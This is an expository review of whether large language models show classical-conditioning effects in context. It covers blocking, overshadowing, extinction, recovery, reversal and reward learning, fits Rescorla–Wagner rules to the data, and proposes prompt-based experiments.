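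Researchers can ask a model for a rating from 0 to 100 even when the company does not release the model's probabilities. But the answer depends on how the question defines the scale, and a model may tend to give round numbers or avoid the ends of the scale. "How likely is the gate to open?" is also a different question from "How effective is the selk?", because something other than the selk might open the gate.

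A forced choice between "open" and "shut" is easy to score, but it hides small differences unless the experimenter samples many answers or uses many versions of the prompt. The order of the options should vary. Some answers may also ignore the required format. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses format compliance separately from the effect of associations on the answers. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories, and finds interference in some models but not others.

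### Blocking in people may need deliberate reasoning

A model could show blocking without learning from prediction errors, because inference can produce the same result. Someone who knows that the tavo opens the gate might see the gate open when the tavo and the selk are both present, and conclude that this reveals nothing about the selk. In *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) tested whether people show blocking and overshadowing when they have no reason to think about the cues.

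In their overshadowing experiment, 139 people pressed a key to report the colour of a word, a shape, or a word inside a shape. Each item appeared in one colour 80% of the time, but the instructions did not mention this. People who had learned the pattern responded faster when an item had its usual colour. This advantage was 31 milliseconds for words after training on words alone, and 42 milliseconds for shapes after training on shapes alone. After training on words and shapes together, it was 36 milliseconds for words and 37 milliseconds for shapes, so there was no sign of overshadowing.

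A second experiment, with 1,240 people, tested blocking by training either words or shapes first and then adding the other. Blocking would make the advantage smaller for the added cue than for the cue trained first. This difference was −2 milliseconds without instructions to learn and 19 milliseconds with them, though the 19-millisecond difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079). The evidence was clearer in error rates, where the blocking effect was −0.2 percentage points without instructions and 2.4 points with them.

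At the end, participants also had to name the usual colour of each item. Even those without instructions to learn did slightly better on the cues trained first (56% correct) than on the added cues (about 52%). With instructions, the figures were roughly 70% and 60%. This resembles blocking, but the cues trained first had also appeared in twice as many training trials, which could explain some of the gap. The extra practice also makes the absence of blocking in the response times more striking.

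Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learned about the added cues but used deliberate judgement to discount them. They acknowledge that incidental learning might still produce a very small blocking effect, or a larger one with longer training or different materials. They also cite a series of 15 experiments by Maes and colleagues in which blocking failed in animals. A language model that shows no blocking is therefore not necessarily less like an animal or a person.

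### What changes when causes add up

Blocking in people is stronger when they learn beforehand that the effects of separate causes add up. A small calculation shows why this supports the reasoning account. Suppose one object in five can open the gate, working objects always open it, and it never opens otherwise. In the control prompt, at least one of the tavo and the selk must work, so the probability that the selk works is 0.2/0.36 = 0.56. In the blocking prompt, the tavo already works on its own, so the pair provides no information about the selk, and its probability stays at 0.20, the same as for an object that has never appeared.

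Now suppose each working object raises the gate by one metre, and the gate rises by one metre in every successful line. In the blocking prompt, the tavo accounts for the whole metre, so the probability that the selk works is 0. In the control, exactly one of the pair works, so the probability is 0.50. Without the instruction that effects add up, the blocking prompt would leave it uncertain whether the selk works.

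This reasoning does not depend on the order of the lines, so it also predicts backward blocking. The delta rule has no term for the instruction, so it predicts the same learning with or without it. An experimenter can therefore run the metre version twice, once with the instruction that effects add up and once with the instruction that one working object is enough and extra objects make no difference. If blocking is much stronger with the first instruction, the model is using more than the record of cues and outcomes.

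Models may also have biases about how causes combine. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents were tested with a blicket detector, a device from child psychology that lights up or plays music when certain objects are on it. The agents reliably discovered rules where any one of several objects was enough, but failed when the device required a combination. A model with this bias might treat the selk as merely uncertain unless the prompt explains that effects add up.

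### Written reasoning and familiar experiments

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a blocking test they might write that the tavo already explains the open gate. Experimenters should run each prompt with and without this reasoning. If blocking appears only after written reasoning, deliberate inference is the likely cause. Finding it in the next-word probabilities as well doesn't rule out inference, because a model can carry out some steps without writing them down.

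*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) classes a mental step as associative if extinction or counterconditioning (pairing the cue with an outcome of opposite value) can change it directly but a reason can't. We could apply this criterion in our experiment by adding a note before the test explaining that the tavo was unplugged whenever the selk was lit. The selk must then have opened the gate on those occasions, so a reasoner should respond more strongly to the selk. If the model's response doesn't change, this supports an associative explanation. A change would be harder to interpret, because a model could learn associations from the record and also follow the note.

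A model might also recognise the experiment from its training text, where blocking is a standard topic. For *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) had GPT-5.2 write questions for 19 classic tasks from developmental psychology, from only a brief description of each. Dhole notes that books and websites discuss several of these tasks extensively, which makes the questions easier to generate. The same familiarity would be a problem if GPT-5.2 were the model being tested.

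Prompts should avoid words such as "conditioned stimulus" and settings with tones, rats and shocks. Even with invented names, a model may recognise the experiment from its structure. To check for this after the test, the experimenter can show the record to the model in a fresh conversation and ask whether it resembles a known study. The overshadowing prompt with changing companions may be harder to recognise than the usual design, and different rules still give different predictions for it.

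### Judging a cause that makes no difference

The closest published experiments on language models give the model trial-by-trial records but usually include only one possible cause. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which a treatment made no difference to recovery. For example, 40% of patients might recover with a pill and 40% without it. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients. The model had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct rating was 0.

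The models gave much higher ratings over ten runs of each scenario. GPT-4o mini averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.1. Gemini gave a rating of 0 in 20.5% of scenarios, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o mini in none. Invented diseases and treatments did not lower the ratings, so knowledge about real medicines does not fully explain them.

This task involves cue competition because the background can count as a cue that is always present, as in Rescorla's experiment with shocks between tones. Under the delta rule, a long record with 40% recovery in both groups would move the background's strength to about 0.4 and the pill's to about 0. A contiguity rule would raise the pill's strength with every recovery that followed it. The high ratings might therefore seem to favour the contiguity rule.

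But the ratings can't settle this. The instructions described 50 as "quite effective", and, as Carro and colleagues note, the models may have avoided extreme answers. The study also included no scenarios in which the treatment worked, so the ratings don't show whether the models could tell a useful treatment from a useless one. All three models date from 2024, and the study did not test whether reasoning step by step would help.

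*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) comes closer to animal conditioning. For example, an agent's history might link the phrase "detailed analysis" to a timeout error. The benchmark then tests whether the agent avoids the phrase or adapts in some other way. The scoring instructions require one neutral cue and one bad outcome. This can test whether an agent learns an association, but a test of blocking would also need a second cue and a control history.

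### Explaining away one of two causes

Research on explaining away uses two causes. Suppose the grass gets wet only when it rains or a sprinkler runs, and each happens independently on half of all days. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain returns to its original 0.5. The effect of learning about the sprinkler is the difference between these two probabilities, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

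*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students on problems of this type. The models and students read about two causes of one effect, such as two social conditions that increase social mobility, and rated the likelihood of one cause on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present.

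Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. The difference described in the rain example was about 0.1 for people and typically much larger for models, and step-by-step reasoning increased it in many models. In some prompts, they replaced variable names with random strings or added irrelevant text. The irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

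They also found that most models gave less weight than people to causes not mentioned in the prompt. This might produce sharper blocking in a model that reasons, because the known causes would have to account for the whole outcome. It would also limit the comparison with human blocking, since people might think of other reasons for the gate to open.

These studies show that many models can make the kind of inference that might produce blocking, but not that models learn less about one cue because of another. The prompts specified which causes produced the effect, so the models only had to judge whether a cause was present on a particular occasion. In a blocking experiment, they would have to work out from the record whether the selk has any effect.

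### When examples fit two rules

Examples in a prompt often fit more than one rule. If every positive review is also short, a model could label a new review by its opinion or by its length. Its label for a long positive review would show which feature it uses. A preference for opinion would resemble overshadowing, but it might come from training. A test for overshadowing would also need a prompt in which only length predicts the label. The features compete if the model relies on length less when opinion also predicts the label than when only length does.

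*From Copying to Composition* separates two strategies in a similar way. Each prompt defines endings for four features and shows three of the four possible combinations. The model must then produce the fourth combination with a new stem. In one prompt, applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying from the most similar example gives "wug-or-um", so the answer shows which strategy the model used. This differs from overshadowing, where two cues compete to predict the same answer, because the competition is between two different answers.

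*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports another effect that is easy to confuse with cue competition. When five models had to retrieve a statement from a long prompt, their accuracy was 97–100% if no other statement used the same key, but 25–52% if at least one did. Neutral text of the same length reduced accuracy only slightly. In these prompts, one cue had several conflicting outcomes, whereas in blocking several cues share one outcome. The result can still inform the design of a blocking test, because it suggests that unrelated lines will interfere less than lines that contradict the rest of the record about the selk.

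### The Rescorla–Wagner equation and mixed contexts

One study has fitted a form of the Rescorla–Wagner equation to large language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave models a question and twenty pieces of text, some relevant and some inappropriate, such as fake news or private data. They used this version of the equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V − γ × the sum of the other strengths)

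Here V is the share of the model's output that draws on one type of text, and γ controls how much the other types count. The shares add up to 1, so the others sum to 1 − V. With λ set to 1, the bracket becomes (1 − γ)(1 − V). A type of text with little influence therefore gains more from an extra piece than one that already dominates the output.

But if γ is 1, as in the original Rescorla–Wagner model, the bracket is always zero and nothing changes, so the adapted equation works only if γ is below 1. The change then depends only on the strength of one type of text, as in the theories before 1972, which did not predict blocking. The types still compete because their shares must add up to 1, but this competition follows from the definition of V and would occur under any learning rule.

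The predicted curve is steep at first and then flattens, and the models' responses looked similar. The table shows the quality of a Qwen2 model's answers at different proportions of inappropriate text. Each score is the average of how well an answer agrees with a reference and how free it is of inappropriate material. GPT-4o assigned most of the scores.

| Inappropriate text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
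|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| With filtering | 74.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| With RW-Steering | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

The first inappropriate piece lowered the original model's score by 12.2 points, and the next eighteen together lowered it by another 14.1. This is a practical weakness whatever the explanation. Many processes produce a curve that flattens, so the result is not strong evidence for the Rescorla–Wagner model. Part of the first drop may also come from the scoring, since an answer can't repeat inappropriate material from the prompt until the prompt contains some.

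As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose RW-Steering, which fine-tunes the model to judge each piece of text before it answers. The training includes extra examples with at most three inappropriate pieces. The fine-tuned model's scores stay almost level as the proportion of inappropriate pieces rises, whereas filtering out the pieces that the model judges inappropriate helps much less once they are common. Because RW-Steering changes the model's weights, its success does not show which rule the original model followed within a prompt.

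The same materials could support a blocking experiment. One source would first lead to correct answers on its own, and then a second source would appear alongside it with the same information. The experimenter would then measure how much the model relied on the second source when it appeared alone or contradicted the first. In the control prompts, an unrelated source would lead to the early correct answers instead of the first source.

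## Extinction and reversal in language models

In a prompt version of extinction, the tavo lights up eight times and the gate opens each time. The tavo then lights up eight more times, but the gate stays shut. Every line of the first phase is still in the model's context when it predicts what the gate will do next, so the probability it assigns to the gate opening can fall only if it gives the old lines less weight than the new ones or infers that the old lines no longer apply.

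The speed at which the expectation falls is a first clue to how the model learns. The delta rule at a learning rate of 0.3 lowers the expectation from 0.94 to 0.66 after one shut gate and to 0.46 after two. A plain average of the tavo's lines falls only to 0.89 and then 0.80. A learner that detects a change can drop its expectation almost to zero after a single line. But an average that favours recent lines falls about as fast as the delta rule, so a second kind of test is needed to check whether the old response can return.

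### Old lines keep competing

Large language models often fail to discount outdated information in a prompt. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a list that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". They then asked for either the first or the latest value of a category. With three values per category, the models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time on average. With 300 values per category, this fell to 3%, while accuracy for the first value fell to 25%. Larger models were better at recalling the first value but not reliably better at recalling the latest. When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category more than half the time.

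It is less clear which old values intrude. With few updates, Chattaraj and Raj found mainly early values intruding, whereas *Unable to Forget* (2025) found mainly values from just before the last update.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that models making this kind of error had still kept the new information. In their dialogues, a user's preference changes several times and the model has to name the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference, a simple classifier that read the model's final internal state still assigned the current preference an average probability of 85%. The average was 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 3–6% when the labels were shuffled.

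Softmax attention can produce such errors because its attention weights sum to one. If nine old values each match the question as well as the current value, the current value gets only a tenth of the weight. When Guo and colleagues shifted attention towards the current value, without changing the model's parameters, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 16% to 95%. These errors therefore seem to come from competition between stored lines, as in averaging, rather than from a running estimate that the model failed to correct.

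Newer models handle simple updates much better. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly when the prompt contained 256 old values. Complicated histories remain difficult. Given logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the current state directly.

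All of these tests are harder than extinction in one respect, because each new value appears only once. A single appearance is much weaker evidence of a change than eight shut gates in a row.

### Why extinguished responses return

Animals also keep what they learned before extinction. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways in which an extinguished response can return:

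- **After a delay.** On the first test, the response can be as strong as it was at the end of training.
- **In a new setting.** The return is strongest in the place of the original training, but it also occurs in a third place that the animal does not associate with either phase. In one experiment, rats had eight pairings of a cue and a shock, then 84 presentations of the cue alone in a different place. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of these but returned in the original place.
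- **After a reminder.** A few shocks without the cue can restore fear of the cue. In Bouton's experiments this required the shocks to occur in the place where the test would happen.
- **During relearning.** New pairings can restore the response faster than they would establish it for a new cue. This varies, and after many extinction trials relearning can be slower than the original learning.

Bouton argues that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first intact. The cue becomes ambiguous, like the word "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The setting determines whether an animal treats the cue as dangerous or safe, and the safe meaning, learned second, depends more on the setting than the dangerous one. Bouton treats time as part of the setting, so a long delay takes the animal out of the situation in which the cue was safe.

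This account predicts that a reminder of extinction will weaken recovery, and Bouton cites experiments that confirm this. The experimenters presented a brief extra signal at various times during extinction. When they presented it again just before the test, less of the response returned, both after a delay and after a change of place.

The return of an extinguished response does not by itself rule out learning from prediction errors. In the revised model from *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the place where extinction happens becomes a safety signal that fades with time, so fear returns after a delay without any second memory. The model also predicts that more fear will return after a delay if the test takes place where extinction happened than if it takes place elsewhere.

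### Recovery tests in a prompt

Each test can start from the same record. In the first phase, the tavo opens the gate eight times and the mirp fails eight times. In the second phase, the tavo fails eight times and the dorn opens the gate eight times, so the gate opens in half the lines of each phase.

| Test | What changes before the final line | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 lines about other objects, half with an open gate | The same 100 lines at the start of the record |
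| Setting | First phase in the north hall, second in the south hall, test in the north hall | Test in the south hall |
| Reminder | "No object lit up. The gate opened." three times | "No object lit up. The gate stayed shut." three times |
| Relearning | One line in which the tavo opens the gate | One line in which a new object opens it, then a test of that object |

The experimenter should run every prompt twice, once ending with the tavo and once with the unfamiliar wib. The response to the tavo has recovered only if it rises by more than the response to the wib. Without this control, Qiao's small networks appeared to show recovery when there was almost none. The control matters most for the reminder, because mentioning three open gates makes "opened" a more likely next word whichever object the prompt ends with.

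Averaging could still produce a rise after the delay. Suppose a model weights each of the tavo's 16 lines by one divided by its age, and for simplicity the lines are consecutive. Its prediction is 0.20 just after extinction and 0.48 after 100 unrelated lines, because by then the two phases are almost equally old. If each line instead has 0.7 times the weight of the line after it, the delay reduces the weight of both phases by the same factor and the prediction doesn't rise. So the delay test shows how a model weights old text, but it can't show that the model stores two separate memories.

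In the setting test, the hall can count as a cue. The delta rule predicted a response of 0.75 in the earlier example with two rooms, so a return of the response there would prove little. We can fix this by having only the tavo open the gate in the north hall and only the mirp open it in the south hall. If there are enough lines for learning to settle, a delta rule that adds the strengths of hall and object predicts 0.11 for the tavo back in the north hall, while a learner with a separate memory for each hall predicts about 1. Retrieval by similarity also predicts a return, because the lines about the tavo in the north hall match the test best. The test can therefore rule out simple unlearning, but it can't distinguish looking up the right lines from inferring a hidden state.

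Guo and colleagues have published the closest data to a reminder test. When their dialogues repeated an old preference near the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference in 75.5–94.5% of cases, almost always the repeated one. The model might have taken the repetition to mean that the user had changed their mind, so they also tried a version that described the repeated preference as out of date. With the wording and number of mentions held constant, moving this sentence closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old preferences in either position. These repetitions differ from the reminder in animal experiments, which is a shock without the cue, because they contain the wrong answer and the model may simply copy it.

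### Reversal with invented words

In a reversal experiment, two cues or options swap outcomes. According to *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning*, the animal has to learn the new outcomes and suppress the old ones, and this suppression is essentially the same process as extinction. Reversal is the closest design to extinction for which researchers have published data on large language models.

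Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used four invented words per session, such as "baf" and "teq". Each word had a correct response, left or right, which earned $25 or $5, while the wrong response earned nothing. A session had 10 to 16 blocks of 15 to 32 trials each, and after each block the correct response for every word switched without warning. For the open models, the prompt listed each earlier word with its correct response and outcome, and they compared the probabilities of "left" and "right" after the current word.

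The important trial after a switch is the first one that shows a second word. Suppose "baf" and "teq" were both "left" words and the prompt now shows that "baf" goes right. A model that adjusts each cue separately, whether by the delta rule or by averaging the lines about "teq", has no reason to change its response to "teq", which has not appeared since the switch. A model that has inferred a switch between two hidden states can answer "right" at once. A single contradictory line is strong evidence of a switch. Blocks last about 24 trials, so the prior probability of a switch on any trial is roughly 4%. If the learner assumes that one line in 100 is wrong, the contradictory line raises that probability to about 81%.

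Copying the last correct response would not produce the same result. Each block has two "left" words and two "right" words, so the copied response would be correct for only one of the three remaining words.

Zeng and Wang first excluded sessions in which accuracy just before the switches was no better than chance. They then tested whether accuracy on the second word, pooled over all the switches in a session, was significantly above 50%. With 12 switches, a model had to be right at least 10 times. By this standard, 16.2% of the sessions with open models showed inference. Guessing would produce 5% or less, and a model that relearned each word separately would usually be wrong on these trials. Across 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the proportion rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.83. It was generally higher for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5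 and two other commercial models, and higher still for people.

In the sessions that passed, the models' accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a switch and about 80% on the next. The 80% figure largely reflects how the sessions were selected, because a session needed at least about 77% to pass. The proportion of sessions that passed is better evidence. It supports change detection in a minority of sessions, while the slow improvement in the others fits either gradual unlearning of each word or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. A plain average of the whole record would do badly, because after every second block each word has about as many "left" lines as "right" ones.

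The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the study excluded 17 of its 58 human participants for overall accuracy below 80%. Someone who relearned each word separately would make at least four errors in a typical block of 24 trials, which limits their accuracy to 83% at most. The exclusion rule therefore probably removed many people who did not infer the switch.

The models also contained information that they did not use. Just before each new word appeared, a classifier could identify the current set of correct responses from a model's internal state about 90% of the time, even in sessions that failed the test. Guo and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between a model's internal state and its answers. Fine-tuning on other sequences from the same task raised the proportion of sessions that showed inference to 76.1%.

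The pooled score does not separate the first switch, which introduces responses the model has never seen, from the second, which restores responses from the first block. At later switches, a model could find an earlier stretch of text in which "baf" went right and copy the responses to the other words from there. Only a jump at the first switch would show that the model expected all the words to reverse together. A larger jump at the second switch would suggest that the original responses had survived, as fast relearning does in animals.

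### When the prompt states a rule

A prompt can also describe the situation in words, and the description may later become false. *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) had four leading models of January 2026 play rock–paper–scissors. In each round, the model chose to play against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, for example Sam, was the better choice, with a 70% chance of winning, 15% of a tie and 15% of losing. For the next 40 rounds, the other opponent was the better choice. In half of the conditions, the prompt contained a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers tested each condition with and without extended reasoning.

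All four models adapted more slowly under the rule. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed their choices after the switch, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted more. Extended reasoning helped little, and its effect differed between models.

The model's near-complete rigidity is evidence against fast unlearning. At a learning rate of 0.3, five straight rounds without a win would lower Sam's value from 0.70 to 0.12, low enough to make Alex worth trying. Plain averaging fits better, because if Sam's win rate fell to 15% and the model kept choosing Sam, the overall average after 80 rounds would still be 0.43. But averaging can't explain why the sentence about Sam made a difference. The model may treat the sentence as a lasting fact and a run of losses as bad luck, or it may treat the sentence as advice to choose Sam. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding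 a sentence saying that Sam might improve with practice, which should help if the model treats the description as fact but not if it is following advice.

Models can also keep repeating a choice when there is no rule to learn. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a game with 100 choices between X and Y, which paid out equally often. At its least random settings, Gemini-2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 44 percentage points, compared with 18 for people. With that much spread, a typical run chose one option about 95% of the time. Models almost always tried X first, and occasional early wins then led them to keep choosing it. A failure to reverse could therefore come from a habit of repeating choices, so the conditions without a rule matter in the rock–paper–scissors study.

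### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments, including reversal tasks. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested it on a game in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. In 32 runs, Centaur showed only a weak and highly variable shift to the better option. In some runs it settled on the first option early and never switched, and in others it chose each option about half the time, as if at random. The original Llama 3.1 70B reversed more clearly.

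Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner in the same game. Namazova and colleagues explain that this can happen because most choices repeat the previous one, so a model that always predicts a repeat is wrong mainly around the switch. If the same model makes the choices itself, it never switches. Training on human choices may have strengthened this tendency in Centaur, because it rewards a model for predicting a participant's next choice and not for winning.

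The result doesn't clearly favour any of the three explanations. Runs that never switch look like a habit of repetition, and runs that hover around 50% show little learning of any kind. Averaging the runs can also hide these differences. If half the runs switch abruptly at different times and the other half never switch, the average declines slowly, just as it would if every run unlearned gradually. Experimenters should examine individual runs before they fit a learning rate.

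### Tests that remain

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a large language model's response to an extinguished cue recovers after a delay, in a different setting or after a reminder. The version with two halls is probably the best one to try first, because the delta rule and a learner with separate memories make very different predictions (0.11 and about 1). An experimenter could then add Bouton's extra signal, a bell that rings in some of the lines where the tavo fails and again just before the test in the north hall. If the bell lowers the response, the model had access to the extinction lines but was giving them too little weight.

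A further prompt could make the open gate gradually rarer instead of removing it all at once. This should reduce recovery in a latent-cause learner, whereas a delta rule with no second memory would show no recovery in either case.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be useful to compare on all of these tests. The hybrid's delta-rule layers can overwrite what the tavo predicted in the first phase, while the softmax layers of both models can still attend to the original lines. Recovery should be weaker in the hybrid if it depends on access to those lines.

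## Learning from rewards given in the prompt

In most of the experiments so far, the model read about events it had no part in. A prompt can also list the model's own earlier choices and the reward for each, then ask it to choose again. The usual task is to choose between two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave this task to Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model. The prompt described four casinos with two machines each and listed past results, such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars". The model made 96 choices, with each result added to the list before the next choice.

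### Fitting a delta rule to choices

Researchers often describe such choices with a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model. Each machine has a value V, which is the payout the player expects from it. If the chosen machine pays r, its value changes by

ΔV = α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. A second equation turns the two values into a probability of choosing machine A:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

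This is the softmax choice rule, and β controls how strictly the player follows the values. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the player chooses A 82% of the time when β is 5 and almost always when β is 20. A computer searches for the α and β that make the recorded choices most probable.

A common extension has two learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes better than expected and α⁻ for outcomes worse than expected. A player who quickly adopts a machine after a win but keeps playing it through a series of losses has a high α⁺ and a low α⁻.

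### Why a good fit is not evidence of error correction

With a single learning rate, we can apply the update repeatedly and write the value after n plays as

V = αrₙ + α(1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ⁿV₀

This is a weighted average of the machine's past payouts and its starting value V₀. At a rate of 0.3, the latest payout has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.15. A model that gives recent lines in the list more weight would therefore make the same choices without computing a prediction error. With two rates, the value is still an average, but the weights depend on the outcomes. A win at a rate of 0.87 leaves 13% of the weight for everything before it, while a loss at a rate of 0.10 leaves 90%.

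The player chooses one machine at a time, so the bracket in the update contains one machine's value instead of the summed prediction that produces blocking. Even if the rule fits these choices well, they cannot show whether a model would add two predictions together.

### Claude 1.3 and its two learning rates

Schubert and colleagues ran the casino task 50 times. The average amount the model lost by not choosing the better machine fell from 9 cents on the first visit to 5 cents on the last. The version with two learning rates fitted the model's choices better than the version with one. Its average rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. People show the same asymmetry in a similar task, but less strongly.

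These rates imply very optimistic values. If we count a win as 1 and start at 0.5, one win raises a machine's value to 0.94, and it takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. A machine that pays out a quarter of the time would have an average value of 0.74 if the model kept playing it.

In a second task, some prompts also stated what the other machine would have paid. For the machine the model had not chosen, the asymmetry reversed, and bad results counted for more than good ones. Schubert and colleagues could simplify the description to two rates, a higher one for results that supported the model's choice and a lower one for results that contradicted it.

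In a third task, half of the lines in some prompts began "someone else played". The learning rates were 0.35 (α⁺) and 0.08 (α⁻) for the model's own choices, but a single rate was enough for the other player's choices, so the asymmetry seemed to disappear there. Between tasks, α⁺ also fell from 0.87 to 0.35, so these rates are not fixed properties of the model.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers on slot-machine tasks with randomly chosen payout rates. These networks earned more than Claude 1.3 or people did, and their fitted learning rates showed all three patterns too. The researchers suggest that asymmetric learning may be a rational strategy in these tasks.

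### How fitting can produce a false bias

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, offers another explanation for such asymmetries. Consider a Bayesian learner who starts out thinking every payout rate equally likely. After n plays of a machine, the next result changes the learner's estimate by

(r − estimate)/(n + 3)

The learning rate is 1/3 on the first play, 1/4 on the second and 1/5 on the third, and it is the same for wins and losses. Yet when Godara simulated this learner and fitted the usual equations with constant learning rates, the fit showed both biases that psychologists report in people. The learner appeared to learn more from good news about the chosen option and from bad news about the other one.

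The false bias appears because a learner whose learning rate shrinks switches choices less and less often. A model with constant learning rates cannot represent the shrinkage, so it can match the rare switches only by giving less weight to results that contradict the learner's choice.

Schubert's small networks had learned to solve the task almost optimally, so they probably behaved much like Godara's Bayesian learner. Their asymmetry may therefore come from the fitting. We don't know whether a shrinking learning rate could produce a gap as wide as Claude 1.3's, but simulating the same casino task could show this.

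Another possible cause is a habit of repeating choices, which produced similar false biases in earlier work that Godara cites. This habit could explain all of Claude 1.3's results. A model that stays with the same machine after a loss seems to have ignored the loss, along with any information in the prompt that shows the other machine would have won. The habit would also explain why the asymmetry disappears after someone else's turn, when the model has no choice of its own to repeat.

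Godara proposes a test that we can adapt for a prompt. The model plays two machines that each pay out half the time until it settles on one. A biased learner, with learning rates of 0.87 after wins and 0.10 after losses, would value that machine at about 0.90, whereas a Bayesian learner would value it at about 0.50. The experimenter then offers a third machine and tells the model that this one pays out 70% of the time. The Bayesian learner should switch to it, and the biased learner should not. A model that tends to repeat its choices might also stay, so the experimenter should also ask it to estimate each machine's payout rate.

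### What newer models do

None of the newer studies below fitted separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, but their results suggest that Claude 1.3's pattern is not general.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Each player made 100 choices between two options and saw the payoffs of both after each choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0, while the risky option had a 90% chance of giving 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10. People and models usually chose the risky option, although its average payoff was negative.

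The models reacted differently from people to the big loss. They mostly avoided the risky option on the next trial and then went straight back to it. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would avoid it for four trials, and only a rate of about 0.9 or more would produce such a strong but short reaction. Across all four tasks, the models chose whichever option had just done better in 78–91% of trials, compared with 67% for people. The surprise of a rare big loss also made people, but not the models, more likely to switch in either direction, even towards the option that had just lost.

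By contrast, the three models in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* rarely switched after a loss. With payout rates of 75% and 25% and the least random settings, DeepSeek switched after 2% of losses, Gemini-2.5 after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. The fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 across all conditions. In nearly every condition, β was at the highest value the fit allowed, and the authors suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to the equations to check whether they are wrong. The models may have kept their choice after a loss because the prompts did not show what the other option would have paid. Horowitz and Plonsky's models, which did switch, were shown that the alternative had done better.

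*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard decision tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards, two of which pay more at first but lose money in the long run. All five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) scored higher than people. All except GPT-4o also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did, which contrasts with Claude 1.3's apparent optimism.

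The models also had higher learning rates in this study, but these rates are not comparable with Schubert's. Li and colleagues used a decay rule, in which each result adds to the chosen deck's total and all the totals fade over time. A higher "learning rate" here means that old results fade more slowly. The rule contains no prediction error and resembles the contiguity rule with fading. It can still describe the choices, which is another sign that a fitted curve reveals little about error correction.

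Another of the tasks stated the odds, so it required no learning. People bet more when the odds were better, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds.

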